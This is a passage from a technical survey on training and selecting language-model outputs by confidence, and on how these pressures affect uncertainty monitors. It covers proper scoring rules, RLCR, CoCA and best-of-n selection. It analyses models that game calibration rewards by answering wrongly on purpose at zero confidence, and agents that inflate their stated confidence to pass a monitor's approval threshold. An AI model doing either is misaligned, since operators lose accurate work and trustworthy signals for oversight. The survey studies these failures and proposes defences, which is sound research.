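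A monitor can also learn a model's errors when the model itself doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their estimator, which bases confidence partly on a record of past successes and failures. When they filled the record with majority votes instead of true outcomes, confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.25 on questions where the majority was wrong. Using a separate model to grade the answers without an answer key worked much better. Its grades matched the true ones 91% of the time, and the estimator built on them had an AUROC of 0.87. A monitor's labels can therefore contain some errors, but they should not come from the agreement that the monitor is supposed to check.

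## Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer with an answer key can use it to grade a model's confidence as well as its answers. The reward is high when the model gives a right answer with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence, so training should strengthen the link between confidence and correctness that an uncertainty-based monitor relies on. Ordinary RLVR tends to leave models overconfident because its reward does not depend on confidence. Adding confidence to the reward helps only if the model's expected reward is highest when it reports its actual confidence, and if it can't increase that reward by changing its answers instead.

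### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence c. A scoring rule turns c and the outcome into a score. The rule is proper if the expected score is highest when c equals p. As a reward, the Brier score is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, and its expected value is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the model does best by stating c = p. With p = 0.7, it scores −0.21 on average for stating 0.7, −0.25 for stating 0.9 and −0.30 for claiming certainty.

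Some rewards that look reasonable are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model with probability p = 0.7 of being right would earn −0.42 on average for stating 0.7 but −0.30 for stating 1. Training would teach it to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 is penalized by 4.61, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) used a reward based on this rule to train models to state their confidence along with answers to factual questions. Calibration improved substantially, including on tasks outside the training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method clips the logarithm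 to keep the penalty finite. It also warns that rewarding calibration alone, as this method does, can reduce accuracy, because a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence.

### When the model also chooses the answer

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a language model chooses the answer that its confidence describes. If the reward depends only on calibration, the model can maximize it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score give this response zero, their maximum. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with each of these scores as the only reward, and accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets.

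A bonus for right answers gives the model a reason to try, provided the bonus is large enough compared with the penalty for miscalibration. Let k be the weight of the Brier score. The reward is then 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one. An honest attempt earns

p − kp(1 − p)

on average, and a deliberate error at zero confidence earns 0. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, honesty earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 for k = 1, but 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 for k = 2. In the second case, the model does better by giving up.

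The table shows what an honest attempt earns at other values of p. The last column adds the same bonus of 1 to the logarithmic score.

| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Giving up pays below p = 0.5 in the third column and below about p = 0.65 in the last.

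Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, that honest confidence is optimal, and that an honest model never earns less when its chance of being right goes up. They prove that a reward meets all these requirements exactly when

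f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

The equality is the condition for a proper scoring rule. It ensures that, at c = p, the expected gain on right answers from slightly higher confidence cancels the expected loss on wrong ones. The condition f(0) ≥ g(0) rules out gaming by ensuring that an honest model's expected reward never falls as p rises. A small increase in p changes that reward by f(p) − g(p) times the increase, and f − g never decreases as confidence grows, so it is never negative if it isn't negative at zero. For the Brier formula, f(0) − g(0) = 1 − k, so the reward is safe if k is at most 1. The logarithmic score fails for every k because f falls without limit near zero. Restricting the range of confidence can fix this. With k at about 0.19, the score is safe for confidences above 1/203.

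To test the theory, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent on some of their test sets. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers removed, and the other two datasets contain mathematics problems. The hybrid reward, which meets the conditions, is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

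| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Logarithmic, k = 1 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 19.2 | 29.2 | 31.7 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the unsafe rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, as expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. On DeepMath, the model gave up entirely, and some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, k = 2 barely changed accuracy, so an incentive to game the reward doesn't always lead to gaming.

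The hybrid's result on DeepMath is an exception to the paper's finding that safe rewards largely preserve accuracy. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives little credit for a right answer at low confidence. At c = 0.1, being right earns only 0.11 more than being wrong, compared with 0.20 under the Brier reward with k = 1 and 1 when the reward depends only on correctness. A reward can therefore give the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose and still give it little reason to work on hard problems.

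Safe rewards also differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. For p = 0.7, the Brier reward with k = 1 deducts 0.04 whether the model states 0.9 or 0.5. The hybrid deducts 0.13 for 0.9 and 0.05 for 0.5. In the experiments, the bias of the trained models mostly followed these differences. A developer who worries more about confident errors than about unnecessary reviews could therefore choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

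When a model games the reward by making deliberate errors and reporting zero confidence in them, the monitor still catches those errors at any threshold, and both calibration and AUROC may even improve. But the model becomes less useful, which an operator will notice only by also tracking accuracy and the share of questions that get an acceptable answer.

### Training accuracy and confidence together

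Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the Brier formula with k = 1. They used GRPO to train the Qwen2.5-7B base model to reason about a question, answer it, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence. The training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

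The table compares the result with signals from a model trained by ordinary RLVR. The separate classifier is a second full-sized model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six datasets on other subjects.

| Signal | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
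| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After RLVR, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it a useful signal with almost no loss of accuracy. But on HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Those probabilities were poorly calibrated, though an operator could probably correct most of the miscalibration with a set of graded answers. RLCR most clearly improved discrimination on the other datasets, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 and no other signal exceeded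 0.60. Its ECE on those datasets was 0.21, so its confidence would still need recalibration.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis. Skipping the analysis shortened its average response from 249 tokens to 113.

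The results were more mixed when the models were trained on mathematics problems. RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. A version that first learned from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis also reached 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

Models trained with RLCR state their confidence after answering, too late to save the computation used to answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) uses a method called CoCA to train models to state their confidence first. The reward for confidence is −(c − p̂)², where c is the stated confidence and p̂ is the share of the model's attempts at the same question that are correct.

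The order of training mattered. When the researchers trained a model for accuracy and then for confidence alone, the confidence reward rose while responses became much shorter, because the model had learned to refuse. When given the problem of finding the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel (the answer is −2), the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

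GRPO compares attempts at the same question, which all share one value of p̂, so a refusal gains no direct advantage over the other attempts by lowering p̂. The collapse may have come from a feedback loop. If refusals tend to come with low confidence, training on hard questions reinforces both. More refusals then bring p̂ closer to zero, which makes low confidence even more accurate. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

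CoCA avoids the collapse by training accuracy and confidence at the same time. It applies the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the correctness reward only to the answer. After training on mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.09 on mathematics and 0.14 on factual questions, compared with 0.54 and 0.66 for the original model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the sum of both rewards on the whole response was slightly more accurate on mathematics than one trained with separate rewards (52.8% against 49.9%), but its confidence was nearly useless on code (AUROC of 0.52 against 0.74).

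As with RLCR, CoCA's advantage over other signals was clearest outside the training domain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe on an RLVR-trained version ranked answers better on mathematics (0.84 against 0.71), but CoCA's confidence did better on code (0.72 against 0.62) and factual questions (0.69 against 0.64). CoCA's confidence is also available after about 10 tokens, whereas on mathematics RLCR needed 840 and majority voting 9,549. However, the score is for the question, so it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

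### What trained confidence tracks

A model can learn to predict its errors in several ways, some of which work better than others on new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models to predict how much probability they would assign to the right option of a multiple-choice question. They used regression with a squared error instead of reinforcement learning and took the targets from an unmodified copy of each model, so a model could not improve its score by answering badly.

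Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from the training data. Some of this increase may come from the switch from stated confidence to a probe's predictions after training.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with two quantities, accuracy and output consistency. They define consistency as

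1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over the M answer options. Consistency measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether or not that option is right. If a model assigns 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy 0.01.

On questions similar to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on similar arithmetic problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about topics not covered in training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it reliably chose a wrong option on many questions. Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency instead when tested on medicine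 or general science.

The likely explanation is that a model can learn from graded examples which kinds of questions it gets wrong, but this knowledge doesn't carry over to unfamiliar topics. On those topics, the model can still use how strongly it favours an answer. Its trained confidence there is then roughly an estimate of what repeated sampling would measure. It takes less compute than sampling but misses the same errors, namely those the model would repeat in every sample. If later training concentrates the model's answers, this kind of confidence should rise too.

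*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to state confidence that matches their internal uncertainty. It reports an improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning with no loss of accuracy. However, a model that faithfully reports its uncertainty will still state high confidence in a false belief it doesn't doubt.

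### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers also apply pressure when they use benchmark scores to decide which models and methods to keep. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most benchmarks encourage models to guess rather than admit uncertainty, because a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing.

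A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering is worthwhile if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0,

which is true exactly when p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

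This penalty is closely related to the confidence rewards. A model that states a confidence c in effect offers to answer under every threshold t below c and to abstain under the rest. Averaging the scores over all thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence, and Tan and colleagues prove that rewards built this way can't be gamed. Giving each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t) produces exactly the RLCR reward, in which a right answer earns 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one loses c².

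Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a very simple uncertainty-based monitor is worth using. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice. If a model judged its own two answers inconsistent, it abstained. The table shows the average scores without and with this monitor.

| Model | Accuracy only, without | Accuracy only, with | Penalty of 1, without | Penalty of 1, with |
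|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The monitor lowered every score based on accuracy alone and raised every score that penalized errors. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore drop the monitor. With stated penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the monitor, so they would have done better by never answering.

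Kalai and colleagues also explain why base models produce false statements even if they learn from error-free text. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain level. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus small terms that include a measure of miscalibration. Facts that appear only once in the training data follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. If 20% of birthdays appear just once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Good calibration after pretraining can therefore require many errors.

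The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models guess, using a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. A model's guessing rate is the share of the questions it did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%, but is not among the three models with the lowest guessing rates.

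A low rate does not by itself show that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, has the lowest rate on the list, at 1%. A weak model can get a low rate by abstaining whenever a question looks difficult, and the rate does not count the correct answers it could have given. Assessing this ability also requires knowing how many questions the model answered and how accurate those answers were.

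### Calibration without knowledge

A model that is right on 70% of questions and always states a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless to a monitor. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for distinguishing easier questions from harder ones. Under the RLCR reward, a model that states its true probability p of being right earns p² on average. Suppose the model learns to recognize that it has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. Its average reward would rise from 0.49 to (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, while its ECE would stay at zero.

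Calibration doesn't require knowledge of the subject. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and a source of randomness.

Suppose it has rained on 65% of the days when a forecaster gave a 60% chance of rain, and on 65% of the days when the forecaster gave 70%. The forecaster now picks one of the two forecasts at random. Rain would improve the record for the 70% forecast and worsen the record for the 60% forecast, while a dry day would do the opposite. With well-chosen odds, these effects balance out, and the calibration error shrinks over time. The proof holds even against an opponent who knows the method and picks each day's weather to spoil the record, as long as the opponent can't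 see the random choice in advance.

The theorem assumes feedback after every forecast, which a deployed language model often doesn't get. But the theorem still implies that a long record of good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster can tell one case from another.

### When high confidence earns approval

The rewards discussed so far depend on confidence only through its accuracy. In practice, high confidence may also bring other benefits, such as letting an agent act without asking a person. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a benefit makes it impossible to combine honest confidence with two other goals.

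In their setting, an agent chooses an action, states a confidence c and may proceed only if c reaches a threshold T. Its payoff is

w_C · S(c, p) + w_A · q(c) · R,

where S is a proper scoring rule, q(c) is 1 if the agent gets approval and 0 otherwise, R is the value of the task, and the two weights set the importance of calibration and approval. The theorem states that no agent can always choose the most valuable action, always report its true chance of success and always get approval, if the best action on some tasks has a chance of success below T. The proof is short: on those tasks, an honest report is below the threshold, so the agent does not get approval.

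This much is no argument against monitors, because a monitor exists to withhold approval in such cases. An operator wants the combination of good actions and honest confidence, and accepts that some tasks will go to a person. The more important result concerns what the agent gains by exaggerating. With the Brier score, it does better by raising its report to T whenever

w_A · R > w_C · (T − p)².

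Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and w_A · R / w_C is 0.01. The agent then reports 0.80 on every task where its true chance is between 0.70 and 0.80, and the monitor approves them all.

Lovén and colleagues also show that an operator can counter this by raising the threshold to 0.90. Only tasks with a true chance of at least 0.80 are then worth exaggerating, so the monitor again approves exactly the tasks it should, even though the reports are no longer calibrated. This mostly shifts the scale of the scores, although tasks between 0.80 and 0.90 now all have the same score. But if the ratio were 0.09, the agent would claim certainty on every task with a true chance above 0.70, and no threshold could keep out the tasks between 0.70 and 0.80. The operator would also need to know the ratio, and a single threshold would work only if the ratio were the same for all tasks.

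The argument's most important assumption is that approval enters the reward, which it does not in RLCR or CoCA. RLCR adds a bonus for correctness, but the size of this bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honesty remains optimal. Approval can still enter the reward by accident. If a developer trains an agent in an environment where a monitor blocks uncertain actions and only completed tasks earn a reward, the agent has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

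The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success on each task. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that models have only a rough idea of this chance on unfamiliar subjects, so their reports would contain ordinary errors as well as exaggeration. The theorem requires honesty on each task as well. Under the usual definition of calibration, an agent with an average success rate of 0.85 could report 0.85 every time, pass a threshold of 0.80 on every task and satisfy all three goals. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that such a report would defeat the purpose of the monitor. A constant confidence of 0.7 has the same problem.

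Finally, the theorem describes the best possible strategy, which training may not find. The paper's main experiment selects the best of several outputs, so it provides only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning would do.

Detecting exaggerated confidence from outcomes alone takes many graded answers. By the paper's bound, about 600 are enough to detect an inflation of 0.10 with a 5% chance of error in either direction, and an inflation of 0.05 takes four times as many. Lovén and colleagues therefore suggest removing the incentive to exaggerate by having a separate critic, rewarded only for calibration, state the confidence. CoCA applies a similar idea within one model by rewarding confidence and answer tokens separately, though both sets of tokens still depend on the same weights. A critic must be accurate near the threshold, and its Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy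 there. An error of 0.05 in the critic's estimate worsens its expected score by only 0.0025, but it can let through every task up to 0.05 below the threshold.

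## Selecting outputs by confidence

A developer can put optimization pressure on an uncertainty signal without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest score. The score may come from the model's confidence or from a reward model. This often makes answers more accurate, but it also favours answers whose scores are too high. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of correctness for an answer selected this way than for one sampled without selection.

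### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the values of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Let μ_i be the true value of option i and V_i its estimate. Suppose every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average. Let s be the selected option and b the one that is truly best. Then

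V_s − μ_s ≥ V_s − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than s. The right-hand side is zero on average, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. The selected option therefore tends to be worth less than its estimate, even though each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof.

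If all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the options differ more. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54, replacing the original figure of 0.22. Errors shared by all the estimates also reduce the average disappointment, since they don't affect which option is selected.

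Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand and choosing the option with the highest resulting average. This removes the disappointment, but Ben-Haim points out that the analyst may not know the probabilities this requires.

Confidence can be calibrated, so that 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and still be vulnerable to best-of-n selection. Developers measure calibration across many questions, while best-of-n selects among answers to a single question. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly in every sample and the other half incorrectly in every sample. Its confidence is 0.9 in nine out of ten samples for the first half and in one out of ten for the second, and 0.1 in the rest. Over all samples, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. A monitor that accepts answers with a confidence above 0.5 passes half of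 all samples, and 10% of those are wrong.

Now the system draws 16 samples per question and returns the most confident. On 81% of the questions that the model gets wrong, at least one sample has a confidence of 0.9. The monitor therefore passes 91% of the returned answers, and 45% of those are wrong. The model's accuracy is still 50%, so selection has made the monitor worse without improving the answers. An operator could still tell the questions apart using the full set of samples, because about 90% of samples have high confidence on questions the model gets right and about 10% do on questions it gets wrong. An operator who uses best-of-n should therefore base the monitor on all the samples, including those the system discards.

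### Why the upper tail decides the outcome

A signal can rank answers very well overall and still fail at the top of its range. Suppose 49% of a model's samples are right and have medium confidence, 50% are wrong and have low confidence, and 1% are wrong and have the highest confidence. The AUROC is 0.98. The most confident of n samples is one of the high-confidence errors with probability 1 − 0.99^n, and a right answer with probability 0.99^n − 0.5^n.

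| Samples | Chance of picking a confident error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% |
| 4 | 4% | 90% |
| 6 | 6% | 93% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at six samples and is lower than with a single sample once n reaches 71. No confidence threshold can reject the confident errors without also rejecting every right answer.

*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robotics. Robometer, a reward model that scores robots' attempts at a task, separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.81 over 20,992 attempts. But in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot had handled the wrong object. Robots made this error in 17% of all attempts, a far higher error rate than in the example, partly because many attempts came from robots trained to score well on Robometer.

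Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the effect as a formula. Let Q(u) be the average accuracy of answers at quantile u of the scores for their question, so Q(0.99) is the accuracy at the 99th percentile. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) shifts towards u = 1. With 64 samples, about half of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. Accuracy can fall as n rises only if Q decreases over some range of u. Recalibration doesn't help, because the formula uses only the ranks of the scores.

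Whether Q decreases at the highest scores depends on how often large errors occur. Suppose a score is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus a random error. A score of 5 then means either a right answer with an error of 4 or a wrong answer with an error of 5. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5. This ratio grows with the score, so the highest scores almost always belong to right answers. With a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution of scale 1, the ratio stays at 2.7 and accuracy levels off. With still heavier tails, as in Student's t distribution, the ratio approaches 1, and the accuracy of best-of-n eventually returns to that of a random sample. Gui and colleagues prove these three results for errors that don't depend on the answer's quality. If wrong answers have more variable errors than right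 ones, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this reversal occurs. A second sample helps if a right answer outscores a wrong answer to the same question more than half of the time, which means an AUROC above 0.5 within that question. With many samples, the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers have the higher maximum. If the scores are normal with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, and σ_w is larger than σ_c, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

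n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

When the means differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, n* is about 3,000 for σ_w = 1.25 but only about 7 for σ_w = 1.5. The AUROC is nearly the same in both cases (0.73 and 0.71), so it gives little indication of how many samples are safe to draw.

Such reversals seem uncommon among real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on one set of programming problems, the eighth of answers the model ranked highest was less accurate than average. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other models, accuracy fell as soon as there was more than one sample, and by 32 samples it had dropped 7.6 to 17.1 points.

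Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as accuracy at the top of the ranking at predicting where a limit on n would help (AUROC of 0.97 against 0.98). A developer who measures ranking accuracy separately for each task would therefore usually notice the problem. However, a test with 32 samples cannot rule out a decline at larger n.

### Confidence and majority voting

Majority voting returns the most frequent answer, so a few confident errors have little effect. With enough samples, it settles on the model's most likely answer even if that answer is wrong, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) bounds how quickly this happens. If there are A possible answers and the most likely one leads the next by γ, a vote over n samples misses it with probability at most

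(A − 1) · e^(−nγ²/2).

With five possible answers, a lead of 0.3 and 100 samples, this is 4.4%.

In the example with 1% confident errors, voting over 100 samples would almost always be right if the low-confidence wrong answers were all different. If they were all the same, that wrong answer would lead by 50% to 49%, and voting would fail more often than not. Picking the most confident of six samples would still be right 93% of the time. Voting is therefore better when errors are scattered and some are very confident, while selecting by confidence is better when the model often repeats a low-confidence error.

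Selecting among samples cannot find a right answer that the model never wrote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions with 16 samples each. Majority voting was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the samples only 43% of the time.

In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) compared ways to choose among Llama-3.1-8B's answers to competition mathematics problems. Picking the answer with the highest self-certainty was much better than taking the first answer, but worse than voting.

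| Method | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Highest average self-certainty per answer | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Votes weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9% | 64.1% |

The fourth method groups identical answers and averages their self-certainty, regardless of how many samples support each answer. A wrong answer that appears once with unusually high confidence can beat a correct one that appears 30 times. Drawing more samples produces more of these one-off answers, so accuracy falls, consistent with the optimizer's curse.

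The last method gives (N − r + 1)^p votes to the answer ranked r by confidence, where N is the number of samples and p is 1.2 in the table. With 64 samples, it beat the other methods by only 0.7 points, so confidence added little to the vote. On a separate mathematics test, self-certainty was the only confidence measure that kept improving up to 64 samples. Others, including entropy and perplexity, levelled off or declined after 16. Selecting by perplexity also tended to favour responses with no answer.

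Selecting outputs by some confidence signals is worse than choosing at random. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) found that P(True) was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, based on 192,512 answers by Qwen3-1.7B to MMLU-Pro questions, sampled at a high temperature. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that, with 32 samples, selecting by a correctness probe worked about as well as voting.

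### Filtering before the vote

Filtering combines confidence-based selection with voting by discarding the least confident answers and voting among the rest. It also limits how much the result depends on the most extreme confidence scores. Best-of-n depends on roughly the top 1/n of answers by confidence, a share that shrinks as n grows, while a filter that keeps 10% of answers always depends on the top tenth.

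Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested such filters on reasoning models with 512 solutions per problem. They measure confidence at each token as

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(v), summed over the k most likely tokens v.

This measure is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low probabilities. The researchers averaged it over a whole solution, over its last 2,048 tokens, or over its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. They kept the 10% or 90% of solutions with the highest averages and weighted each solution's vote by its confidence. The table shows accuracy on three mathematics competitions when the filter kept 10%, or about 51 solutions.

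| Model and competition | Majority of 512 | Filter on whole solution | Filter on last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 93.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% | 88.9% |

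Fu and colleagues ranked solutions by their least confident stretch. Keeping only the top 10% improved accuracy in 12 of 20 combinations of model and competition, by up to 9.4 points, and reduced it in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. Keeping 90% was safer but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. The method can also stop unpromising solutions early, which cut the number of generated tokens by up to 85%.

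The paper attributes the losses to rare cases where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer. Each competition in the table has about 30 problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's drop from 92.9% to 80.3% amounts to roughly four problems. Confidence would not have revealed these errors, since the filter kept only confident solutions. Agreement would not have helped much either, since those solutions mostly gave the same wrong answer. A large difference between the vote before and after filtering would be a better warning sign, and checking for it requires no extra samples.

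*Majority of the Bests* (2025) also limits the influence of rare errors. It repeats best-of-n on many random subsets of the samples and returns the answer that wins most often. This works if the right answer wins more often than any other, even if it wins well under half of the time, but it can't correct an error that usually wins.

### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models also make errors, and one way to detect these errors is to train several reward models and see where their scores disagree. Disagreement indicates uncertainty about the score, much as disagreement between sampled answers indicates uncertainty about the answer. Developers have used this signal both to select outputs and to train models, which puts it under optimization pressure.

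Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or

average score − λ · variance of the scores,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. A much larger reward model played the part of human judgment. With either method, its rating of the selected answer never declined as n rose to 12,500. When the researchers mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons, optimizing the plain average did eventually make answers worse. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model eliminated it.

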